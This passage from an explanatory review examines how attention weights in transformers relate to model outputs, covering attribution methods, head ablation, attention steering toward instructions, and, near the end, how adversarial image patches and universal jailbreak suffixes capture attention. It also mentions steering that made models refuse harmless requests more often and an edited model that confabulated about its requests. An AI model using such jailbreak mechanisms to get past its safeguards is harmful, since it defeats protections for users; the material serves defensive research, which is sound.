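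This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about overwriting weights, and neither shows that only the original weights could have produced the output. Bhardwaj and colleagues also constructed their alternatives at random, so a head may be able to produce others, and they still regard attention weights as prone to non-uniqueness. They suggest restricting the alternatives by using smaller keys, which did not reduce accuracy in their tests. On film reviews, a one-layer model scored 88.4% with keys of one entry and 80.3% with keys of 64.

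### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes one output number, such as the score of the token the model chose, and distributes it backwards through the layers until every input token has a share, called its relevance. At a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If a sum of 10 consists of 8 from one input and 2 from another, they receive 80% and 20% of its relevance. In principle, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The method was originally for images, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure how much individual heads matter.

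Unlike rollout, relevance propagation accounts for value vectors, feed-forward layers and the separate heads. The difficult step is attention, where the model multiplies weights by values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for this step. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

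We can apply both rules to the earlier example in which token 1 had a large weight but contributed little. The second entry of the head's output, 0.42, decided between "yes" and "no", so we distribute that number.

| Token | Weight | Relevance through values only | Relevance through values and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

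The values-only rule gives token 1 a score of zero, although blocking that token would change the answer. AttnLRP correctly gives it a negative score, because token 1 kept the entry low by drawing weight away from token 2. AttnLRP also assigns −0.12 to the query, so its scores add up to −0.04 instead of 0.42. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't preserve the total.

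AttnLRP looks like the better rule here, but tests on whole models are less clear. You et al. fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and correlated each method's scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard et al. (2026) used models that identify a cell's type from its active genes. Two of these, based on Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, are language models that read a list of gene names, while scGPT is an encoder without a causal mask. For each model, they removed inputs from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and scored each method by how differently the model's output behaved under the two orders. The scores are comparable only within a row.

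| Model and measure | Random | Rollout | Relevance, values only | Relevance, AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on SST, correlation | – | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| BERT on IMDb, correlation | – | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M, removal order | 0.013 | 0.017 | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Gemma2-2B, removal order | 0.005 | −0.002 | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT, removal order | −0.008 | 0.885 | 4.948 | 5.140 |

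Relevance propagation beat rollout in every comparison. Rollout was close to random on both language models but not on scGPT, as we would expect from the bias towards early tokens, though the models differ in other ways. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this measure to choose their propagation rules, which gives relevance propagation an advantage, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

Neither attention rule was consistently better. You et al. found that holding the weights constant helped most in BERT's middle and later layers. They suspect that the softmax rule goes wrong there because it assumes small changes, but removing a word can be a large change. The best correlation with the results of masking single words was only 0.52.

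Tests on images are harder to interpret. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a vision transformer, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object in 83% of images, compared with 64% for rollout and 61% for a random pixel. This shows that AttnLRP's heat maps are more plausible, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful, and the study's standard measure of faithfulness couldn't distinguish between the methods.

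Relevance propagation can also give two answers for the same function. An example from You and colleagues is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3, splitting the relevance equally at each step gives 2, 3 and 4 relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the result by 24.

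New architectures also need suitable rules. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of their seven vision transformers because the published tool had no attention rules for the others. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works at the level of basic operations instead, and covered all but one of 31,465 operations in 15 models, including a state-space model. It can therefore be used on hybrid models, which have attention weights in only some of their layers, but this coverage doesn't show that its scores are faithful.

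### Where a head attends and what it copies

A relevance score for a word doesn't explain why a head attended to it or what the head copied. Elhage and colleagues studied these questions separately. For the first, they used the product of the head's query and key matrices, W_QᵀW_K, which they called the query-key circuit. For the second, they used the product of its value and output matrices, W_O W_V, which they called the value-output circuit.

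In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, both circuits can be written as tables over the vocabulary. The query-key table shows how strongly each token attends to any other token. The value-output table shows how attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

This separation can make a head raise the scores of wrong words. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which raises the score of "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". But the value-output circuit receives only "keep" and has no information about which word is attending. The head must therefore also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and other parts of the model have to correct for this. A heat map would show a sensible link from "in" to "keep" but not the higher score for "bay".

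The same approach handles the relay better than rollout, which multiplies only the attention patterns. When one head reads what another has written, their joint attention pattern is the product of their individual patterns, and what they pass on depends on the product of their value-output matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If the second head's value-output matrix discards what the first one wrote, the product of the matrices is close to zero, and the path carries almost nothing, however large its attention weights are.

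### Why a head attends there

Mixing affects keys as well as values, so the word that attracts a head's attention may not be the word it copies. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described are an example. Suppose a text mentions "Captain Moss" and later says "Captain" again. At the second "Captain", an induction head attends to "Moss" and makes it more likely as the next word. This works because a head in an earlier layer has copied "Captain" to the position of "Moss", where it became part of the key. The first "Captain" is therefore the reason for the large weight on "Moss". In an idealised induction head, replacing "Moss" with another name would leave the weight unchanged, but replacing the first "Captain" would remove it.

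In larger models, a key may combine dozens of such influences. Researchers try to separate them by breaking hidden states down into features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used features to map how a language model arrives at an output, but held the attention weights fixed, so its maps could show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Later that year, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by breaking down the attention scores.

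The method works because an attention score is a dot product. If the hidden state at the attending position is a sum of features fₐ with strengths sₐ, and the state at the other position is a sum of features g_b with strengths t_b, the score is

Σₐ Σ_b sₐ t_b (fₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_b) / √d_k

Each term belongs to one pair of features. For instance, Kamath and colleagues found that a model answering a multiple-choice question attended to the right option partly because of features that marked an answer as correct.

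A large term doesn't necessarily explain a large weight, because softmax weights depend only on differences between scores. Suppose a model is about to state a date and the text contains two dates. A pairing of "needs a date" with "is a date" might add 3 to the score of each. If another pair of features subtracts 0.4 from one date's score because that date is in brackets, the head gives the other date about one and a half times as much weight. This difference comes entirely from the second pairing, although the first explains why the head attends to dates at all.

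Features also leave part of each hidden state unexplained, and this part can affect the score. The labels are researchers' interpretations, usually based on texts in which a feature is active, so a feature labelled "correct answer" might instead respond to something that often accompanies correct answers.

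## What happens when attention is changed inside the model

Breaking down an attention score can show why a head attended to a word, but not whether the model's answer depended on that attention. To test this, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and compare the new answer with the original.

### Removing, blocking, copying and biasing

The simplest intervention removes a whole head by setting its output to zero. In the three-token example, this changes the head's output from (0.12, 0.42) to (0, 0), and the model still outputs "no" because the second entry stays below 1. But a head may never output zero in normal use. Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation, which instead replaces the head's output with its average over a data set. If that average were (0.3, 1.2), the model would output "yes". Zeroing tests whether the model's output depends on the head at all, while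 averaging tests whether it depends on what the head computed from this particular text. Neither method separates the effect of the head's attention weights from that of its values, because each removes both at once.

Attention knockout is a narrower change that sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that some positions cannot attend to others. It can be applied to one head or all of them, and in one layer or several. Knockout measures the combined effect of losing a token and redistributing its weight to other tokens, as blocking token 1 in the example showed.

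Researchers can find the route that information takes by blocking attention at different layers and positions. In the two-layer relay, where information from token 1 reached token 3 through token 2, blocking token 3 from attending to token 1 would change nothing, but blocking token 2 from attending to token 1 in the first layer would stop the information from reaching token 3. We could apply the same approach to a fact by blocking the last position of "The capital of France is" from attending to "France", a few layers at a time, and checking which blocks lower the probability of "Paris". This would show which layers carry information from "France" to the last position, but not where the model stores the fact. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya cite earlier work that located such facts mainly in the feed-forward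 layers of GPT models.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another. In a variation on the "Captain Moss" example, a second prompt has "Doctor Moss" instead, so an idealised induction head no longer attends to the name. If copying the head's attention weights from the first run into the second makes "Moss" likely again, then "Moss" was unlikely in the second run because those weights were missing.

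If one prompt contains "Captain Moss" and another contains "Captain Reed", the head attends to the name in both. Copying its attention weights from one run into the other therefore changes nothing, but copying its output should replace one name with the other. Patching can thus separate where a head attends from what it copies. The patched values come from a real run, but mixing two runs may still create a state the model would never produce by itself.

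The last intervention adds a number b, called a bias, to chosen attention scores. This multiplies e to the power of each of those scores by eᵇ. If the chosen tokens had a combined weight of w, their new weight is

w eᵇ / (1 − w + w eᵇ)

In the example, adding a bias of 2 to the third token's score raises its weight from 0.05 to 0.26. The other two weights fall from 0.77 to 0.60 and from 0.19 to 0.14. The head's output becomes (0.32, 0.55), so the model still writes "no". A larger bias on token 3 wouldn't change the answer, because the second entry of that token's value is 1, and the second entry of the output would stay below that. Adding 2 to token 2's score instead raises the output's second entry to 1.28, and the model writes "yes". Whether the same bias changes the answer depends on the values of the tokens that gain weight.

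### Heads whose attention follows the question

Some heads seem to retrieve the part of a prompt that a question is about. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested whether attention patterns can identify these heads in three language models that accept audio. In each recording, six people read in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Without an intervention, the models described the right speaker on 6 to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

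Das asked about each speaker in turn, recorded how each head divided its attention at the last position of the prompt, and calculated two scores per head. The first is the amount of attention on the speaker asked about. The second, selectivity, is that amount divided by the head's total attention to all six speakers. A head that puts 0.09 of its attention on that speaker and 0.01 on the other five combined has a selectivity of 0.9. A head that puts 0.1 on every speaker has a slightly higher first score, but its selectivity is only one sixth.

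For each score, Das took the 100 highest-scoring heads, added a large bias towards one speaker's segment and an equal one against the other five, and checked whether the model then described that speaker. Das also chose heads by their selectivity on a written version of the task, measured in the text-only model each audio model was built on or a close relative of it. The table shows how often the intervention worked. The last two columns come from a smaller set of recordings.

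| Model | Most selective heads | Heads with most attention on the speaker | Heads chosen on written text | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3% | 64.7% | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| SALMONN | 90.7% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 15.0% |
| Ultravox | 99.0% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 45.0% |

We can redirect the answer through heads whose attention moves with the question, even when we select those heads without using audio. Selecting heads by the amount of attention was less reliable. In Ultravox, this gave an almost entirely different set of heads, and biasing them mostly produced descriptions that matched no speaker. Those heads were also about 17 layers away from the ones whose attention moves with the question, so their depth may explain part of the failure.

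The random heads are a less reliable comparison than they appear in the table. When Das drew five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox, their success rates ranged from 0.8% to 65%. Researchers who compare their chosen heads with only one random set could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a small difference.

It is also unclear how the bias worked. In Ultravox, a bias of 5 had almost the full effect, but only 17% of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. The rest came in roughly equal parts from the prompt text and the attention sink. With a bias of 2, the other speakers accounted for 82% of the gain. Das suggests biasing the sink alone to see how much of the steering remains, but has not tried this. The results show that these heads can redirect the answer, but the model may never shift its own attention this strongly.

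### Heads that a model can do without

A head that gives most of its weight to an attention sink seems idle, so removing it should have little effect on the model. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 language models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. For every question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored how idle each head looked, set the outputs of the most idle-looking heads to zero, and checked the model's accuracy. Their 12 scores included the head's average weight on the first token, measures of its value vectors, and the length of its output vector. The table shows what share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

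| Model | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

In Qwen2.5-14B, about a tenth of the heads had unusually large weights on the first token and hardly mattered for these questions. But in most models, attention weights failed to identify many heads that were not needed. The table somewhat overstates how well the other scores did, because it uses the best one for each model. Still, one score, the length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, did best for 8 of the 14 models.

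The failure in OLMo-2 arose because most heads selected for their first-token weight still gave that token little attention, so there was little reason to expect them to be idle. On MMLU, an average first-token weight of only 0.077 was enough to put a head in that model's top 15%.

A head that is idle on one kind of text may matter on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Their own method chooses heads separately for each input, so the 12% is not a fixed set of heads that a developer could delete.

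### When one head covers for another

Removing heads one at a time can underestimate them because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, later components can compensate for a missing one.

Suppose a model writes "yes" if two heads together add more than 1 to some entry of the hidden state. The heads could cover for each other in either of these ways:

| | Head A adds | Head B adds | Head B adds when A is missing |
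|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate heads | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Backup head | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

In both cases, removing A alone leaves the answer at "yes", and removing both heads changes it to "no". To tell the cases apart, we have to record what B adds while A is missing. A backup head must also be in a later layer than the head it backs up, because heads in the same layer read the same hidden states, so removing one cannot change what another computes.

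If a backup head takes over when attention head A is removed, the answer doesn't change, but A's attention weights still correctly show where the model got its information in the original run.

Das's experiments show a related tolerance. Random subsets of about two thirds of the 100 selective heads still redirected the answer on 86 to 94% of trials. But in Ultravox, on other recordings, cutting the set from the top 100 heads to the top 50 lowered the success rate from 98% to 69%. The effect is spread across the heads, so it weakens substantially only when many are removed.

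### Steering a model towards its instructions

If attention drives behaviour, raising attention on an instruction should make a model more likely to follow it. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method called PASTA. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the weights on everything except the highlighted text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so they sum to one. This is equivalent to adding about 4.6 to the highlighted text's scores.

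To select the heads, the researchers steered each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that did well on all of them. LLaMA-7B performed best when they steered 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. The highlighted text is the instruction in the first three rows, the opening sentence of a biography in the fourth, and the new fact in the last.

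| Task | No steering | Heads chosen on other tasks | Heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format: format correct | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Answer in JSON: answer correct | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Name a person's occupation | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Prefer a new fact to an outdated one | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

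These effects are large, and they mostly carried over to tasks that weren't used to choose the heads. But in the second row, where the heads were chosen on other tasks, the model produced valid JSON more often and the right answer less often. In GPT-J, a model of similar size, steering even the heads chosen on all four tasks raised correct formatting from 29% to 92% but lowered correct answers from 25% to 19%. LLaMA-7B did worse on the JSON task with every head steered than with none steered. Zhang, Singh and colleagues suggest that this amplified the instruction and weakened other information the model needed.

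Later methods steer every head and still work well. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) introduced SpotLight in *Spotlight Your Instructions*. It adds a bias only where the instruction gets less than a target share of a position's attention, usually 10%. They tested seven models on IFEval, a benchmark of easily checked instructions such as writing more than 400 words. All seven followed every instruction on a larger share of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42% to 51%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%. With PASTA, the same two models reached only 44% and 52%.

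In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler method, InstABoost, which adds the same bias to the instruction's attention scores in every head. They chose the size of the bias, up to about 3, using separate examples. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the added attention changed the manner of the answers more than their accuracy. Success at expressing a requested emotion rose from 69 to 88%, and at adopting a requested persona from 86 to 93%, while question answering stayed at 63%. Success at avoiding toxic text went from 64 to 62%, a change well within the margin of error.

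The formula for a bias helps explain why PASTA needs to select heads and the other methods don't. The table shows what each method does to a head that starts with a given share of its attention on the instruction.

| Share before | InstABoost with a bias of 2 | SpotLight with a target of 10% | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

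When PASTA raises a head's attention to the instruction from 0.05 to 0.84, only 0.16 is left for the rest of the prompt. If this happened in every head, the model's output could easily fail to address what the user had asked. SpotLight leaves at least 90% of each head's attention for other text, unless the head already gave the instruction more than 10%. InstABoost barely changes heads that gave the instruction almost no attention, so it is somewhat selective even though nobody chooses which heads to steer.

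The gentler methods can also make a model follow an instruction too strongly. In an example from Guardieiro and colleagues, a model was told to sound sad and asked, "How do you define art?" With SpotLight's target set to 40%, its answer expressed deep sadness but didn't mention art. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse certain harmful requests and found that a higher target also made them refuse harmless requests more often.

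Each of these studies found that its own method did best, so their rankings are weak evidence of which method is better. The improvement over no steering is more convincing, because several groups found it in different models and tasks. It shows that attention weights can affect behaviour, but not that a model ignored an instruction because it attended to it too little, since a large enough increase in attention can overcome a failure with some other cause. Venkateswaran and Contractor also left testing the effect of emphasising unimportant text to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the change in behaviour depends on the meaning of the emphasised words.

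### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tested a different use of the same kind of bias. They suspected that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help a model carry information across a sentence. If so, giving these tokens more attention should improve predictions that depend on earlier words. They added up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer of four small models, and repeated the test with different random seeds.

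| Model | Parameters | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 2 | Worse by up to 5.0 points |

The bias raised average attention to function words five tokens back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The gains at short distances were significant in OPT-1.3B, but over all distances that model's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's computation rather than controlling it, and that function words contribute through their hidden states, not through the attention they receive.

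The experiment has serious limits. Two of the four models, including the one that showed signs of harm, had only two runs each. The largest loss, five points, came with a bias of 0.1, which can raise a weight by at most 11%, so it may well be noise. Dangal and Shakya also don't define what the points measure in this experiment. They checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that an attention sink or a saturated softmax might have absorbed the bias at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

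Even at a distance of five tokens, the measured attention to function words rose by only 16 to 24%. This is oddly small, because a bias of 2 multiplies a small weight by up to 7.4. In a single head, a group of tokens would gain so little only if it already had about four fifths of the attention. The average may have included content words, which lose weight under the bias. The starting values, 0.0113 for OPT-1.3B and 0.0112 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly match the paper's averages over all tokens at that distance, 0.0113 and 0.0110. If content words were included, attention to function words rose by more than reported, which would make the lack of benefit more striking.

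Two other experiments in the paper support its conclusion less strongly than Dangal and Shakya suggest. In one, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word by 0.007, while inserting random words in random places lowered it by 0.029. They argue that a new comma helps because it adds a new hidden state, while a bias only directs more attention to existing states. This is plausible, but in a standard transformer, other positions can use the comma's hidden state only by attending to it. The result therefore shows only that extra attention to existing commas may not help, not that attention to the new comma doesn't matter.

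In the other experiment, models were given four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya see this as the opposite of what attention would predict. But as the distance grew from 5 to 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the model whose attention fell less did better. GPT-2 is better evidence for their view. Its attention fell by 92%, almost the same as LLaMA-3.2-1B's, yet it succeeded in only 10% of trials, where guessing would give 25%.

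### Which words and which heads

The size of the bias probably doesn't explain why function words gave such different results from instructions, because a bias of 2 is well within the range that Guardieiro and colleagues used. Steering every head probably doesn't explain it either, since SpotLight and InstABoost also do that. Steering can also help small models, as when SpotLight raised Qwen2.5 3B's IFEval score from 42% to 53%, although none of the steering studies used a model as small as GPT-2.

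The choice of words is the more likely explanation. An instruction usually contains information that appears nowhere else in the prompt, and it often conflicts with other text about what the model should do. Function words appear throughout a text, so a bias towards all of them spreads the extra attention over many tokens and takes it from the content words around them. This resembles the example at the start of the section, where a bias towards token 2 changed the answer but no bias towards token 3 could. The studies also measured different things, and a model can start writing in JSON without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

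An experiment with value vectors shows that the choice of heads also matters. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave models a system message from the developer that conflicted with the user's message, for example by asking for English when the user asked for French. For each head, they calculated how much each instruction contributed directly to the score of the model's likely next token. They selected heads in which the user's instruction contributed more, then multiplied the value vectors of the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then followed the developer's instruction across four versions of the test.

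| Heads edited | Obeyed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 7–11% |
| Selected by contribution | 79–86% |
| All | 81–86% |
| A random half | 59–69% |
| Only those not selected | 5–16% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the heads that the contributions had identified. Editing every head worked about as well, but made the output collapse into repetition 14 times as often, though still in only 0.29% of cases. When Zeng and colleagues steered attention weights directly, models obeyed the developer 58 to 79% of the time. This was far more than without steering but, in every version of the test, less than with edited values. Editing values may work better because scaling a value vector changes only that token's contribution, while raising one attention weight lowers all the others in the head.

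Researchers still choose heads in very different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes each head in turn, measures how much the model's uncertainty changes, and steers the 100 heads with the largest effect. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) steers about a quarter of the heads in each chosen layer, picking those that already attend most to the relevant code. In Das's results for Ultravox, the heads that attended most to a passage were almost useless for steering, which is a reason to be careful with the second approach.

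None of these studies applied the same bias to instructions and to function words in the same model, which would be the most direct way to test whether the choice of words explains the difference.

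## Whether attackers succeed by capturing attention

Researchers who edit attention weights while a model runs can often change what it writes. Attackers usually control only the text or image that the model receives, so those experiments don't show that attacks work through attention. The claim that they do combines four premises:

1. Capture: an attacker's input can make chosen tokens receive unusually large attention weights.
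2. Control: those tokens then largely determine what attention heads output.
3. Cause: this control is why the model does what the attacker wants.
4. Remedy: attention is therefore the flaw that developers should fix.

Each premise can hold while the next one fails. The evidence for capture is good, but it gets weaker further down the list.

### Capture in image models

Some of the clearest evidence that attackers succeed by capturing attention comes from image transformers. These models cut a picture into square tiles and turn each tile into a token, which can usually attend to every other token. Many image classifiers also have a class token that collects information from the tiles, and the model uses this token to identify the object.

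Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, replaced one tile in the top left corner of each photograph with a patch computed to mislead the model. They had full access to the models' internals. The table gives the models' accuracy on 1,000 photographs with the most damaging patches in the paper's main comparison.

| Model | Share of the picture replaced | Accuracy without the patch | Accuracy with the patch |
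|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger pictures | 0.17% | 86.4% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger pictures | 0.17% | 82.0% | 39.8% |
| ResNet50, which has no attention | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% |

In the transformers, tiles from all over the picture attended to the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute this to the positions of the queries and keys, which formed two clusters some distance apart in the heads they plotted. If the patch's key moves towards the queries, it becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

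A small patch can disrupt object detection far from where it sits in a picture. In one version of DETR, a transformer that finds objects, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture lowered the precision score from 54 to 2 out of 100, even though the score excluded objects mostly under the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues attributed the drop to a single token out of at least 625.

A patch needs more than an out-of-place appearance to capture attention. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) shows examples in which attention does not concentrate on a naturally corrupted patch and the model still classifies the object correctly. With an adversarial patch in the same image, attention concentrates on the patch and the model misclassifies the object.

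Later work found attention capture in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averaged across all heads the attention from the instruction's words to each part of the image. Normally this attention went to the robot arm and nearby objects. With an adversarial patch in view, first-layer attention moved mostly to the patch.

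Large weights on an odd part of a picture don't prove that anyone has attacked the model, though. In ordinary pictures, the class token also attends strongly to a few tiles from uniform background areas, according to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). In OpenCLIP, these tiles first stand out after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons respond strongly to them, and they draw strong attention only afterwards. A large attention weight can therefore originate outside the attention mechanism.

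The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that capturing attention caused the errors. Patches that Lovisotto and colleagues computed without regard to attention had already cut ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%. Those patches may have drawn attention anyway, as Gu's did, but the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether they did. ResNet50 has no attention mechanism, but a small patch also cut its accuracy substantially, to 31% when the patch was in the centre of the picture.

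### What a captured head outputs

Suppose an attacker adds a fourth token with the key (3, 0) to the three-token example, and the query stays at (2, 0). The new token's dot product is 6, its score is 4.24, and e to the power of that score is 69.6. The total of the exponentials rises from 22.0 to 91.6, so the fourth token receives 76% of the weight. The other three fall to 18%, 4% and 1%.

The head's output now depends mainly on the fourth token's value vector. The model still writes "yes" if the second entry of the output is above 1, and a token's projected share is still its contribution along the output's direction.

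| Value of the fourth token | Weight of the fourth token | Head's output | Projected share of the fourth token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fourth token | – | (0.12, 0.42) | – | no |
| (0, 0) | 76% | (0.03, 0.10) | 0% | no |
| (0, −1) | 76% | (0.03, −0.66) | 115% | no |
| (0, 2) | 76% | (0.03, 1.62) | 94% | yes |

Changing the fourth token's value vector changes the output but not the attention heat map. With a value of zero, the token acts as an attention sink, and the output shrinks to 24% of its length but keeps its direction. With a value of (0, −1), the output's main component changes sign, and with (0, 2), the answer changes.

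An attacker who draws attention to a token can control the output only if that token's value vector is reasonably long. In BERT, the lengths of value vectors varied fairly little within a head, so a token with three quarters of the weight would usually supply most of the head's output. Attention sinks are the main exception.

But even a token with a value of zero can change the model's response. Suppose the rest of the model refuses a request whenever the second entry of the output is above 0.3. The entry is originally 0.42, so the model refuses. Adding such a token as the fourth lowers the entry to 0.10, and the model complies. An attack could therefore work purely by drawing attention away from other text.

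Lovisotto and colleagues also measured how slight changes to the input affect a head's output. The effect through the attention weights was typically a twentieth or less of the effect through the values in most of the early layers they examined, but nearly half in the last layers of some models. These results show that changing the input can alter a head's output while hardly changing its attention weights. They cover only slight changes, though, and replacing a whole tile can still shift the weights a great deal.

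A token can also gain attention weight while losing influence over the output. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an edit to a model's internal state that makes it write about a different topic from the one requested. The edited model attended to the requested topic more than usual, but it still wrote about the injected topic every time, even when that attention was removed. In the unedited model, the same attention was crucial. The edit changed the model's internal state directly, so this was not an attack through its input.

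### The route from a suffix to the answer

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that capturing attention causes attacks on language models to succeed. It studies jailbreaks that add a short, unreadable suffix to a harmful request, mainly in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. In chat models, a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer mark where one turn ends and the next begins. These tokens can attend to the whole prompt, and the answer starts right after them.

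Ben-Tov and colleagues first used attention knockout on 1,000 successful attacks. They blocked attention from one group of later tokens to the suffix, in all layers, and checked whether the attack still worked. The model nearly always refused when they blocked attention from the fixed tokens, but only sometimes when they blocked it from other groups, such as the opening words of the answer. When they set the opening words themselves, blocking attention from the fixed tokens to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix did more than get the model to begin agreeably.

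They then tried the reverse with activation patching, using 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair made the same request, but the attack had failed in one and succeeded in the other. When they copied the attention outputs at the fixed tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

Finally, they measured the suffix's projected share of the attention output at the last fixed token, summed over all heads in a layer. They used 30 requests to compare several kinds of suffix, including random text, harmless facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the share of the unreadable suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of any other kind. The harmful request contributed much less than usual.

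Among 350 of these suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have a larger share. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20, where it was 0.55, and there was none in the first and last layers.

### What the suffix experiments show about large weights

Since attention carries all influence between positions in a standard transformer, a suffix can change the answer only if later positions attend to it. Blocking all of that attention would stop the suffix from working whether it had received 5% of the weight or 95%. Blocking all attention to a question would also stop a model from answering it, but we wouldn't say the question had hijacked the model.

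The knockout result still shows that the suffix acts mostly through a few fixed tokens just before the answer, not directly on the words of the answer. But it doesn't show that unusually large weights are the cause. Patching doesn't either, because it copied the outputs of attention, which depend on the value vectors as well as the weights.

The projected shares come closer, although a contribution also combines a weight with a value. Ben-Tov and colleagues report a similar relation when they use the largest attention weights on the suffix instead of its contributions, so the weights are at least part of the explanation. They also found the same trend among attacks that the model had refused. A suffix can therefore have a large share at the fixed tokens and still fail, so capture isn't sufficient for success.

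The paper's most direct test of large attention weights was a defence. It picked the 1% of connections between the user's text and the fixed tokens that had the largest weights, and reduced those weights to a tenth of their value. It did this without information about which part of the text was the suffix.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before | Attacks that succeeded, after | Score on MMLU, before | Score on MMLU, after |
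|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
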